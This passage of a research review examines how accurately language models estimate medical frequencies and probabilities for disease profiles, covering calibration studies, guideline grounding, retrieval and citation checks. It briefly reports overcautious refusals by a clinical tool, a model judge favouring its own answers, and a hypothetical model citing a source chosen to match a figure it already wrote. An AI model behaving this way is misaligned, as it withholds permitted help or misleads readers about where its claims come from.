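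*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with a more independent standard, ten US datasets that include four national health surveys. The questions were about how a frequency varies between groups, such as what share of people of a given age have ever used marijuana. A model scored 0 if it did no better than a simple guess, such as 50% for everyone, and 100 if its figures were statistically indistinguishable from the dataset's.

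Researchers tested open models, whose weights are public, in two ways. First, they asked, for example, whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and treated the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the frequencies. Second, they asked for the probability directly and offered ranges of five percentage points. When the question specified one characteristic, such as age, the best average score was 22 from token probabilities and 41 from direct answers. With two to five characteristics, the best scores were 17 and 33. A model's token probabilities are therefore a poor guide even to the frequencies it would state if asked.

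GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two commercial models, did better than the open models on 63 of the harder tasks. But giving every group the national average would have scored 46 on those tasks, and Plečko and colleagues conclude that all the models' scores would fall close to 0 if that average were used as the baseline. The models' poor estimates of how risk varies between groups matter more for a Synthea module, which needs separate risks by age and sex, than for a disease profile that gives only one overall prevalence.

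The models did best on arrests, census data, college degrees and occupations, and worse on all the health surveys. In a small follow-up test, GPT-4.1 could search the web on 11 tasks where it had scored 0, and it scored 0 on all of them again.

### Turning words into numbers

Clinical texts often describe a frequency with a word, which a model must interpret if it has to write a number. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots what ten such words mean. The table compares some of the chatbots' answers with the European Commission's definitions for side effects and with how people interpreted the words on average in earlier studies.

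| Word | European Commission | People's average | Averages of the four chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 1.6–6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 18% | 9.5–15.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 59% | 16.5–65.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 41.8–80.0% |

In drug leaflets that follow the European definitions, a "common" side effect is one that affects up to 10% of patients, so a model that converted the word into 30% would overstate the risk at least threefold. The correct conversion depends on the source, since "frequent" in the Human Phenotype Ontology means 30–79%.

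The chatbots also disagreed with one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote both MITRE profiles, put "common" at 16.5%, while Gemini 2.0 put it at 65.5%. Claude put "usual" at 15.1%, although people take it to mean about 75%. Jackson and colleagues studied answers to patients' questions, so they did not test whether the same misreadings occur when a model writes a disease profile.

### The probability that one patient is ill

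In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-4 100 times on each of five short cases that 553 clinicians had answered in an earlier survey. The table shows the median estimates after a test result.

| Case | Result | Reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Positive | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
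| | Negative | 10–19% | 25% | 50% |
| Breast cancer | Positive | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| | Negative | under 0.05% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | Positive | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| | Negative | 0.4–3% | 5% | 5% |
| Urinary infection | Positive | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
| | Negative | 0–0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| Hypothetical disease | Positive | 2% | 2% | 95% |
| | Negative | 0% | 0% | 5% |

GPT-4 solved the hypothetical case, a basic statistics exercise, almost perfectly, but did worse when it had to supply the medical figures itself. In the heart case, it estimated a 3% probability of disease before the test, within the reference range of 1–4%, but raised this to 69% after a positive result. It greatly overestimated the effect of that result, multiplying the odds of disease by about 72, whereas the midpoints of the reference ranges imply a multiple of about 3.

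In the urinary case, the question described the patient as having an infection, but she had only harmless bacteria in her urine. Some clinicians noticed the error, but GPT-4 apparently relied on the description. It estimated a 26% probability of infection before the test, when the correct figure was at most 1%.

Rodman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians before testing and after every negative result, partly because its estimates were more consistent. A hundred runs of one model naturally vary less than the estimates of 553 people. In the urinary case, the clinicians' median estimate before the test was 20%, closer to the truth than GPT-4's 26%. Their average error was still larger (32 percentage points against 26) because some clinicians gave very high figures. In Healio's *Artificial intelligence accurately estimates diagnosis probabilities*,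 Rodman likened the model's estimates to people's spot judgements rather than to an epidemiologist's calculations.

Two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, did much worse on real patients in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers converted the records of 660 patients in a US hospital into text that gave their age, vital signs and laboratory results. The models then estimated how likely each patient was to have sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. The researchers asked for a percentage and, separately, used the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". They scored how well the estimates separated patients with a condition from those without it, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The stated percentages averaged 50.9 and the token probabilities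 49.9.

The token probabilities also show that calibration alone can be misleading. They always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so every patient effectively received a probability of about 33%. The average calibration error was 7 percentage points for both models on sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, but 21 and 25 points on heart failure, which 11% had. The models looked better on sepsis mainly because its frequency happened to be closer to 33%.

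The stated percentages were unstable. Llama's calibration error for heart failure fell from 77 points to 1 when the text also gave the patient's sex. Sex affects the risk of heart failure, but far too little to explain such a change. A conventional statistical program did better on all three conditions, but Gao and colleagues had trained it on records from the same hospital, which gave it an advantage.

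Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that newer models' probabilities are more informative. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. In one session, a model gave the probability that a patient had the condition. In a separate session, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability included everything relevant in the model's judgement, also knowing its decision would not help predict who was ill.

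In every combination of model and task, the decisions contained some information beyond the stated probabilities, though usually not much. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The stronger models' stated probabilities therefore summarised the judgement behind their decisions fairly well, but they could still be inaccurate.

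Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities were consistent with each other. If half of a group smokes, and the risk is 30% for smokers and 10% for non-smokers, the risk for the whole group must be 20%. All the models deviated from this rule more than a simple program trained on the true probabilities did, and the models that did well on the decision test did not necessarily do well on this one. A disease profile could have the same fault if a model wrote the overall and subgroup figures separately. A reader can find the inconsistency by checking the arithmetic, even without knowing which figure is wrong.

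### Why the figures may be wrong

One possible cause is that models are trained on sources that disagree. Kramer and colleagues describe the information on incidence in the medical literature as "often incomplete and contradictory". A model trained on it could produce a compromise that isn't right for any particular group of patients. The chatbots interpreted "common" more as it is used in everyday language than as the European definition specifies, which fits this explanation because everyday usage is presumably far more frequent in training text. But none of these studies traced a wrong figure to conflicting documents.

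The evidence is mixed on whether models do worse on facts that their training text rarely mentions. The nanochat experiments suggest that they should. In EBMQA, GPT-4 was right more often on common disorders than on rare ones (58.7% against 53.2%), but Claude 3 was right more often on rare ones (64.4% against 60.5%). Claude 3 had declined to answer a larger share of the questions on rare disorders, which may have removed many of its weakest answers. Plečko and colleagues found no relation between a model's accuracy on a question and a rough measure of whether the question had appeared in its training text.

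When they had a choice, the models often gave no figure. Claude 3 declined 36% of EBMQA's numerical questions but only 5% of the others. The four chatbots gave no number in 31% to 94% of their answers to ordinary patient questions about words such as "rare", until Jackson and colleagues instructed them to give one. The MITRE prompt also pushed the model to give numbers by banning vague words, although it let the model leave out sections for which information was unavailable.

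It is less clear that models do worse without an "I do not know" option. Without it, accuracy on 100 EBMQA questions fell from 64.3% to 59.3% for Claude and from 55.8% to 53.3% for GPT-4, but neither drop was statistically significant. Claude's results in the main test are more suggestive, because they fit a tendency to choose the middle range when unsure. It was right 81% of the time when the correct answer was the middle range, 47% when it was the low range and 37% when it was the high range. GPT-4 showed the reverse pattern, so this tendency is not general to language models.

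In the first MITRE profile, the model may also have copied figures from the example in its prompt. The example describes an unnamed disease in 13 statements. The first 13 statements of the hyperthyroidism profile cover the same subjects in the same order, and many of the figures are similar.

| Item | Example in the prompt | First hyperthyroidism profile |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 4–6 to 1 | 5–10 to 1 |
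| Most common age | 30–60 | 20–50 |
| Family history | 25–35% increased risk | 20–30% increased risk |
| Harmful exposure | Toxins, 1.5–2 times the risk | Smoking, 2–3 times the risk |
| Diet | Deficiencies, 15–25% increased risk | Excess iodine, 10–20% increased risk |
| Most common cause | Autoimmune, 70% | Graves' disease (autoimmune), 65% |
| Second cause | 10–15% | 15% |
| Third cause | 5–10% | 10% |
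| Fourth cause | 5–7% | 5% |
| Severity of symptoms | "Grade 10" to "grade 70" | "Degree 20" to "degree 80" |

The shared order is weak evidence that the model copied from the example, because the prompt told it to follow the example's structure. The severity scale is stronger evidence, since a medical source on the thyroid is unlikely to describe symptoms as running from "degree 20" to "degree 80". The risk factors also suggest copying, because both texts give the increase as a percentage for family history and diet but as a multiple for the harmful exposure.

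Still, copying is an inference. The printed prompt refers to supplied documents, which the model did not have when it wrote the first profile, so the team must have used a different, unpublished version for that run. Someone on the team could also have adapted the example from an earlier thyroid profile, which would explain the similarity. And some figures differ clearly, such as prevalence, which is 2–3% for the example's disease but 0.5–1% for hyperthyroidism in the profile. Anyone with access to the model could test for copying by changing the percentages for the example's causes to, say, 40%, 30% and 20% and running the prompt several times. If the figures for Graves' disease and nodular goitre changed with them, the model would be copying.

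### Writing the probabilities into a table

In some recent systems, a language model writes its probabilities into a table once, and an ordinary program then does the calculations. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that interviews patients. Its table contains a starting probability for each disease and the probability of each finding in people with that disease. The figures can come from patient records or, where there are none, from a language model, which first lists the findings for each disease and then estimates how often they occur.

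During the interview, the language model only handles the language. If a patient says "I think I had a fever", the model records the finding, its value and how sure the patient seemed. The program then updates the probability of every disease by Bayes' rule and chooses the question that should, on average, reduce the uncertainty most. It gives a diagnosis when one disease passes a set threshold. If none does within the permitted number of questions, it gives no diagnosis. Raising the threshold produces fewer diagnoses but fewer errors.

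Kesmen and colleagues tested whether the calculation helps when the figures come from a language model. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 each wrote a table for 18 diseases. MoBayes, using a cheaper model from the same family to handle the language, matched the accuracy of the larger model alone among the cases in which each gave a diagnosis. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 also invented the patients. If a model overestimated how often a disease causes fever, its patients would probably have fever too often, so the test could not expose the error.

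Cases from US medical licensing questions were a fairer test, because they were written without the model's table. Using figures from the small model GPT-5.4-nano, MoBayes correctly diagnosed 76% of 50 cases, compared with 66% for the best model working alone, a difference of only five cases.

In *ProbMedTOD*, Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) took the links between diseases, symptoms and risk factors from medical reference pages and used Gemini 3.8 Flash to estimate the strength of each link. They compared the model's symptom probabilities with those calculated from a million synthetic patient cases. On a measure of distance where 0 means identical, the model's estimates scored 0.38, compared with 0.41 for random draws from a fitted bell curve and 0.50 for numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. Saley and colleagues regard this as support for the estimates, but the margin over the bell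 curve is very small.

A system can still rank diseases usefully with rough probabilities. The team replaced parts of its table, one after another, with parts derived from the million cases, and scored how near the top of the list the correct disease came, with 1 meaning that it always came first. Correcting the links raised the score of a small language model using the table from 0.54 to 0.67. Correcting the probabilities as well raised it only to 0.70. A simulator needs accurate probabilities because it reproduces each frequency directly in the records it generates.

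The probabilities calculated from the table were also overconfident. Saley and colleagues reduced this overconfidence on both synthetic cases and real hospital notes by fitting a single correction that made all the probabilities less extreme. The problem may arise partly because the calculation treats symptoms as independent evidence even when they tend to occur together. Large models gained little from the table. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had supplied the table's probabilities, ranked diagnoses no better with it than without it.

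The stronger argument for a table is that people can inspect and correct it. In one printed example, ProbMedTOD lists coughing up blood as occurring in 90.4% of pneumonia cases. A doctor would see at once that this is far too high. It may be a slip, since the figure for coughing is also 90.4%. Someone can find the entry and replace it with a better figure, which the program will then use for every patient. When a model gives a diagnosis directly, a similar error may affect the answer without appearing in it.

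Kesmen and colleagues point out that a hospital could also replace the whole table with one for its own population, without retraining the language model. That requires a record of which population each figure describes. Saley and colleagues could not compare their starting probabilities for diseases with those from the million synthetic cases, because Gemini had estimated theirs for the general population, while everyone in those cases was ill.

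## What changes when a guideline is supplied

A model with a guideline in front of it can copy a figure that it would otherwise have to produce from its weights. This is the main argument for grounding, and it rests on five premises:

1. The source contains the fact that the profile needs.
2. The passage with that fact reaches the model.
3. The model reads the figure together with its conditions, such as the country, the type of patient and the length of treatment.
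4. The model follows the source where its intrinsic knowledge disagrees.
5. Where the source has no answer, the model reports the gap instead of filling it.

One figure from the MITRE case, the share of Graves' patients whose disease goes into remission on drugs, tests all five. The first profile, which the model wrote without sources, gives 30–50% after 12–18 months. StatPearls, one of the texts supplied for the second profile, reports 20–30% in an older American study and 50–60% in Europe and Japan. The second profile, which was meant to describe the United States, gives 45% after 15 months.

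### How much sources help on average

Models tend to perform better with sources, but the average gain is moderate. A meta-analysis of clinical tasks found that retrieval multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.35 compared with a language model alone (95% confidence interval 1.19–1.53). A model that is right 60% of the time would improve to about 67%, and one that is right 90% of the time to about 92%. The average covers very different tasks, so it doesn't predict the gain for a disease profile. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on clinical text. Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*, write that it is unclear how retrieval, fine-tuning and combinations of the two compare in effectiveness.

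Supplying a guideline did not help in one direct test. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of artificial intelligence-generated and physician-generated patient education materials*, had three models each write a leaflet on early diabetic kidney disease twice, once with the American Diabetes Association's guideline attached as a PDF and once without. Seven kidney and diabetes specialists rated the leaflets without knowing who or what had written them. For ERNIE Bot 4.0, a Chinese model, the guideline made no significant difference to accuracy, completeness or safety. GPT-4o's leaflet was less complete with the guideline, and the one by ChatGLM4, another Chinese model, was less complete and less safe.

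The evidence that the guideline made the leaflets worse is weak. Each model wrote only one leaflet of each kind, and none of the three differences would remain significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons (three models on three criteria). A kidney specialist who worked from the same guideline wrote one of the two highest-rated leaflets, so the guideline was usable. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble extracting text from the PDF or handling a long document. The leaflets also had to suit readers with a sixth-grade education, so they could include few exact figures. The study therefore can't show whether a guideline makes a model's numbers more accurate.

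How a guideline is written can matter as much as whether the model has one. In an early experiment described in *The Potential and Pitfalls of using a Large Language Model*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to identify patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a rare liver disease, from hospital records. With a basic guideline in the prompt, GPT-4 found 95% of the patients, but only 40% of the people it identified had the disease. With a more elaborate guideline, both figures were 86%. This version split the decision into steps and added worked examples, so the improvement may have come from the examples rather than extra clinical content.

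### Getting the figure to the model

The first premise holds for the remission figure, because StatPearls contains remission rates. It fails for palpitations, because neither StatPearls nor Subramanian's article gives a percentage for them, so supplying those two texts could not have improved the profile's figure of 80%.

The MITRE team pasted in the full texts, so the model also received the remission rates. Retrieval is less dependable. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of answering clinicians' questions from British guidelines, including local ones from the National Health Service (NHS) and national ones from NICE. The baseline used ordinary retrieval on short sections of the guidelines. The returned sections contained 65–86% of the words in the reference answers, depending on the program that converted the text into vectors. Only 12–24% of the returned words were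 in the reference answers, so a clinician would have had to read a lot of irrelevant text.

Small technical choices changed what the system found. Adding a sample question to each section's index entry raised one program's recall from 65% to 80% but lowered another's from 84% to 79%. A hospital would therefore have to test retrieval on its own guidelines. A search for the remission rate could return a passage about relapse, which uses many of the same words.

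In the team's other methods, a model first chose one guideline from an index, then received the whole guideline and extracted the answer in one of four ways. The table shows results for the open model gpt-oss-120b on 96 questions about short guidelines from a London hospital. Precision and recall again compare the words in each answer with those in the reference answer.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Average length |
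|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the relevant sentences | 79% | 83% | 45 words |
| Select line numbers | 54% | 94% | 109 words |
| Draft an answer from memory, then find supporting sentences | 42% | 87% | 118 words |
| Extract the smallest safe set of sentences | 74% | 80% | 45 words |

When a model selects line numbers and an ordinary program copies out those lines, the answer cannot contain invented wording. The MITRE team also numbered its source lines, but the model wrote its own sentences and cited the line numbers.

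Ive and colleagues prefer line selection because a missing instruction can harm a patient, although copying had the better balance of precision and recall. They built the reference answers for these questions by selecting guideline lines, which may have favoured line selection.

Line selection worked less well on full NICE guidelines, which averaged about 5,200 words. GPT-5-mini selected so many lines that its answers averaged 441 words, compared with 28 for the reference answers. Drafting from memory recovered the most medical terms (95–97%) with all three models tested on these guidelines. The draft apparently helped the model find the right part of a long document, so a model's own knowledge can make a source more useful. When the team first narrowed each guideline to about 800 relevant words, line selection again had the highest recall.

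Older models could not process a long document. In the 2023 experiment by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, GPT-4 found 70% of patients with herpes simplex infections, while a rule-based program found 93%. GPT-4 had room only for the discharge summary, and some records mentioned the infection only in other notes. Current models accept far more text, but a long guideline can still lead them to return too much or miss something.

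### Keeping a figure with its conditions

StatPearls gives a place for each remission rate. A profile for the United States should have used 20–30% and mentioned that the study was old, or explained why it used another figure. The second profile gives a treatment time for its 45% figure but no country.

In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on whether models preserve such conditions. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to turn NICE's guidance on pancreatic and lung cancer into rules that a program can run. One recommendation is to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over who have weight loss and at least one of seven other findings, such as back pain or new diabetes. A correct rule must include the age limit, the weight loss, the requirement for at least one other finding, and the word "urgent".

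The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then defined the relationships between them (such as a patient having a symptom), and finally wrote the rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original recommendation. The model correctly handled the CT recommendation and other rules that had numerical thresholds.

The model's most common error was to leave out part of a recommendation. It sometimes dropped "urgent", or recommended surveillance without stating that it was for pancreatic cancer. It also made errors with the order of events. It consistently failed to represent bile duct drainage as a separate step when the instruction was to scan patients before draining the duct. Invented content was rare. In the only case in the pancreatic rules, the model wrote "pancreatic protocol CT" where the guideline had only "CT", probably because the longer name appeared often in the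 surrounding text.

Only about 55% of the lung cancer rules were fully correct, which was not significantly different from the 58% scored by a simpler method that wrote the rules in one step. The prompt's worked examples all came from the pancreatic guideline, so they may have been less useful for the lung guideline, which has more varied wording.

The team then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions supplied by specialists. The guideline called for 77 recommendations across these patients. The system made 59 of them (a recall of 76.6%) and added 7 that it should not have made (a precision of 89.4%). The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 82.5%. A single rule accounted for 7 of the 18 omissions. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of these errors to the step that converted the patient descriptions into facts, not to the rules themselves. The patient descriptions triggered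 only about 64% of the rules, so the rest remain untested on cases.

Omissions also depend on how short the answer has to be. Three clinicians from the *SafeLLM* team checked two sets of 96 answers against the London hospital's guidelines.

| Rating | Line numbers | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 60 | 49 |
| Minor omission | 8 | 18 |
| Major omission | 0 | 16 |
| Minor addition | 22 | 12 |
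| Major addition | 6 | 1 |

In an answer about pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, the shorter method kept the main treatment but left out follow-up with a heart specialist and a drug to protect the stomach, even though the prompt had specifically asked for all safety-critical information.

A disease profile has the same problem, because each point is only a sentence or two long. "Remission occurs in 45% of cases after 15 months" fits easily, but it is harder to also include the country, the study's date and the type of patient. The record format suggested earlier for test figures would help here too, since an empty country field is easier to notice than a missing phrase.

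### When the source and the model disagree

The second profile's remission rate may come from the model's own knowledge, even though the profile was grounded. The rate, 45%, is outside both of StatPearls' ranges but within the first profile's 30–50%. The second profile's 15 months is also the midpoint of the first profile's 12–18 months. Both numbers may instead have come from Lee and Pearce's review or an editor, so this is only a suspicion.

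Researchers can test for conflicts between a source and a model's own knowledge by altering the source. *ClashEval*, a 2024 benchmark by Wu, Wu and Zou, contains more than 1,200 questions, some on drug doses, with documents in which the researchers had changed the answer. Six models, including GPT-4o, replaced their own correct answer with the document's wrong one in more than 60% of cases. They did this less often when the altered answer was far from the truth, and more often when their own answer had a low token probability.

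Those models are now old, but the result shows why a small error in a source can be more dangerous than a large one. A model might reject a misprinted remission rate of 95% but accept one of 35%. A model's own answer about clinical frequencies is also likely to be uncertain. This uncertainty makes grounding more effective when the guideline is correct, but it spreads the error when the guideline is faulty or outdated.

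A supplied guideline should clearly be more reliable than the model's own knowledge when medical definitions have changed since the model was trained. Zhang, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 to diagnose 25 cases of chronic lung disease and related conditions, and it got six wrong. Three of those errors probably occurred because experts had changed the definitions after GPT-4's training ended. A current guideline would have contained the new terms.

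It is less clear what a model should do with the American remission rate, because it comes from an old study and newer evidence in the model's training text might justify a higher figure. But if the model silently combines the old figure with the newer evidence, the reader gets a number that matches neither the source nor any other identifiable study. A better profile would give the source's figure and note the disagreement separately, so that an editor could decide.

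In the hospital-record experiment, GPT-4's explanations showed that some of its correct decisions drew on accurate medical facts that were not in the supplied guideline. In some incorrect decisions, it misread the guideline or cited a diagnosis that was not in the patient's record.

### When the source has no answer

If the Synthea module needs separate remission rates for men and women and none of the supplied texts gives them, the correct entry is "not stated". But an instruction to provide percentages may lead a model to write two plausible numbers instead, and they would look the same as figures from the source.

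A model that selects line numbers cannot invent a figure, because it can only return existing text, but it can still return an irrelevant line. In the *SafeLLM* experiments, four of the 96 answers that clinicians checked were irrelevant. The guidelines contained an answer to every question, so the experiments do not show how often a model would correctly return nothing when there is no answer.

The executable NICE rules produce a different error when information is missing, because the program treats any fact not in the patient's data as false. For example, one rule applies to people who have an abnormal pancreas on a scan but no jaundice. If a doctor never recorded whether the patient had jaundice, the program assumes there was none and applies the rule. Gupta and colleagues warn that a working system would have to distinguish an absent finding from an unrecorded one. A disease profile needs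 the same distinction, since a blank for a symptom's frequency does not mean 0%.

### General models against clinical products

The best-known recent comparison tested three general models against two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, all of them commercial products. Eric Oermann and colleagues, most of them at the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health, published it in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* describes both clinical tools as drawing only from clinical sources. They did not perform best, which suggests that good sources alone are not enough.

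The first of the study's three stages used 500 questions from MedQA, a question set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second used 500 tasks from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers against criteria written by doctors. The third used 100 questions that doctors at NYU Langone had asked the hospital's own GPT system. Twelve US physicians, three for each answer, rated the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written them. The scores come from Dennstädt's *Medicine*, a report for the German technology site heise.

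| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google Search AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Some of the gaps are small. For example, Claude beat OpenEvidence on MedQA by three questions out of 500. The gap on the doctors' questions is more convincing because, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the general models did better on most individual questions, not only on average.

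The physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems, but in their comments they often noted that answers from OpenEvidence and Google left out information relevant to safety. UpToDate refused 19% of the doctors' questions, while the general models refused 1–3%. A refusal is the right response if a tool's library has no answer, but it can also come from an overcautious filter.

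### The dispute over the study

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology. Its main scientific objection was that the general models' training data could have included the public test questions and their answers. It also argued that HealthBench rewards arbitrary style choices, citing a case where its tool lost 20% for not using a particular email header. Finally, it complained that the researchers had added the doctors' questions only after peer reviewers criticised the other two tests.

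The record supports the last point. The team's first version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used only MedQA and HealthBench. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* confirms from the published peer reviews that a reviewer had called the original design circular. But reviewers often ask for another experiment, and the added test on private hospital questions answered the contamination objection better than the original tests could, because the general models could hardly have memorised the answers.

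OpenEvidence had itself advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam in 2025. It later tested a new model, Darwin, on MedQA. TechTarget reports that Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%. That difference is about two questions, so MedQA can no longer separate the best systems.

The company also accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It claimed that they had asked for access to its software for a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and journal required. Kucharski says he cannot judge claims about private events.

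UpToDate's objection is more relevant to disease profiles. The company complained that the study had no rigorous clinical reference standard and that nobody could reproduce it, because the team had published its scoring guide and sample questions but not the full set. The physicians rated answers using their own judgement, so a fluent answer with a wrong percentage could have scored well. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that general models would have an advantage in such ratings because they are more conversational. Even so, she and Adam Rodman, who led the study of GPT-4's probability estimates, found the doctors' questions the most compelling part of the work.

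The study compares whole products, so it can't isolate the effect of grounding. OpenEvidence and Claude differ in their underlying models, training, instructions and answer style as well as their sources, and the companies that make the clinical products keep most of those details private. Neither Dennstädt nor TechTarget reports whether the general models could search the web. If they could, the study compared different kinds of retrieval. If not, a stronger model's own knowledge may have helped more than a weaker model's sources. Testing the effect of grounding would require running the same model with and without the clinical library.

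### A second comparison with the opposite result

A few weeks later, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which all had web search switched on. The study used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, and 149 physicians judged the answers. In each comparison, a physician from the relevant specialty saw two anonymous answers side by side and, on each of five criteria, chose the better one or called them equal.

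The main measure was the percentage of comparisons that a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality, at +38.8. However, the physicians in this main analysis saw no citations, so they judged source quality from the text alone. A smaller group who saw the citations gave broadly similar results.

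OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians. The researchers were not affiliated with the company but had agreed the plan with it. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. Answer length may also have affected the results, because GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons and all the systems did better on accuracy when their answer was the longer one. OpenEvidence still led among physicians without an OpenEvidence account, but by less.

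Each study took its real-world questions from a platform belonging to one side, and that side won. The source of the questions cannot fully explain why the results differ, because the studies also disagreed on HealthBench, which both used. In the *Nature Medicine* study, a panel of AI models judged the HealthBench answers, and OpenEvidence came well behind the general models. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence came first, with +14.1 on accuracy. The grading method therefore probably matters as well, although the general models and perhaps OpenEvidence had also changed between the studies.

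AI judges do not always favour general models. When Feng's team had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the physicians' comparisons, the judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best. They disagreed about the rest of the ranking, and GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers.

The two kinds of product may suit different tasks, judging by how Rodman uses them. He told Spichak that he looks up simple things, such as drug doses, in OpenEvidence and asks a general model for a second opinion on difficult cases. Finding a remission rate is closer to looking up a dose, but neither study measured whether the systems reported such figures correctly.

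### Chosen documents and the model's own search

The general models in Feng's study had to find their own sources on the web, while OpenEvidence supplied medical literature, so the result offers some support for curated collections. The *Nature Medicine* study offers less support, because Google's AI Overview, which summarises ordinary search results, scored about the same as the two clinical tools. The underlying models also differed in both comparisons.

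Earlier experiments that switched search on and off for one model gave mixed results. Knauer and colleagues found that web search helped Gemini with the details of famous cancer trials, but it did not help GPT-4.1 with population frequencies. A search for a named trial leads to an obvious paper, whereas there may be no single page that answers a question about how a risk varies by age.

*MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a task much closer to writing a disease profile. Seventeen language models and research agents wrote reference entries on tumours. A research agent plans its own searches and combines what it finds. The team compared the results with 50 entries from the World Health Organization's classification of tumours, which cover subjects such as epidemiology, diagnosis and prognosis. The best system scored 0.631 out of 1.

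That score combines a language model's rating of each entry's general quality with measures of how many of the WHO's individual claims the system reproduced, how many of the same sources it found, and whether its references supported its claims. The source measure gives 40% of its marks for the number of references, whether or not they match, so an agent that cited as many works as the WHO but none of the same ones would still score 0.4 on that measure. No system wrote the entries from a set of documents chosen by experts, so the benchmark does not show how much better a curated set would have been.

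A search for the Graves' remission rate would probably return studies from several countries with different lengths of treatment. The hard part is choosing between them, and a person who selects the documents in advance makes only some of those choices. One of the three texts the MITRE team selected contained two conflicting remission rates, so someone still had to decide which rate applied. The finished profile doesn't record who decided or why.

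## What a citation shows and what it does not

A reference for the second profile's 45% remission rate would have given an editor a way to start checking the figure. How much the reference proved would depend on what the editor checked. A medical citation has to pass five tests, and it makes sense to apply them in order because the early ones are quicker.

| Test | Question | Thyroid example that fails |
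|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does the source exist? | A profile cites a 2022 trial of Graves' disease that nobody ran. |
| Identity | Does the reference lead to the intended document? | The reference names Lee and Pearce's *Hyperthyroidism*, but the link opens the StatPearls chapter with the same title. |
| Support | Does the document state the claim? | A profile cites StatPearls for palpitations in 80% of cases, but StatPearls gives no percentage for them. |
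| Context | Does it state the claim for the same population, threshold and target condition? | The second MITRE profile applies a progression rate of 3.5% a year to all subclinical disease, but the cited review gives 2–5% for the severe grade. |
| Origin | Did the writer take the claim from the document? | A model writes from memory that an antibody test detects 98% of Graves' cases, then searches for a page that gives 98% and cites it. |

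*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, makes similar distinctions between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim and whether it fits the user's situation. It adds that citations, as usually displayed, often establish only whether the source exists.

The origin test is different because the claim in the example is fully supported. The problem is how the model chose the source. Other studies of these antibody tests found sensitivities between 71% and 97%, and a model searching for "98%" would skip them. A reader would reasonably assume that the figure came from a survey of the evidence.

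A citation can be useful even if its link leads to a different source from the one named. *Prompt matters*, a 2024 study of chatbots' answers about a urological condition, had a category for such links when the source they led to still contained the information. A reader who followed one could confirm the claim.

### Missing and invented references

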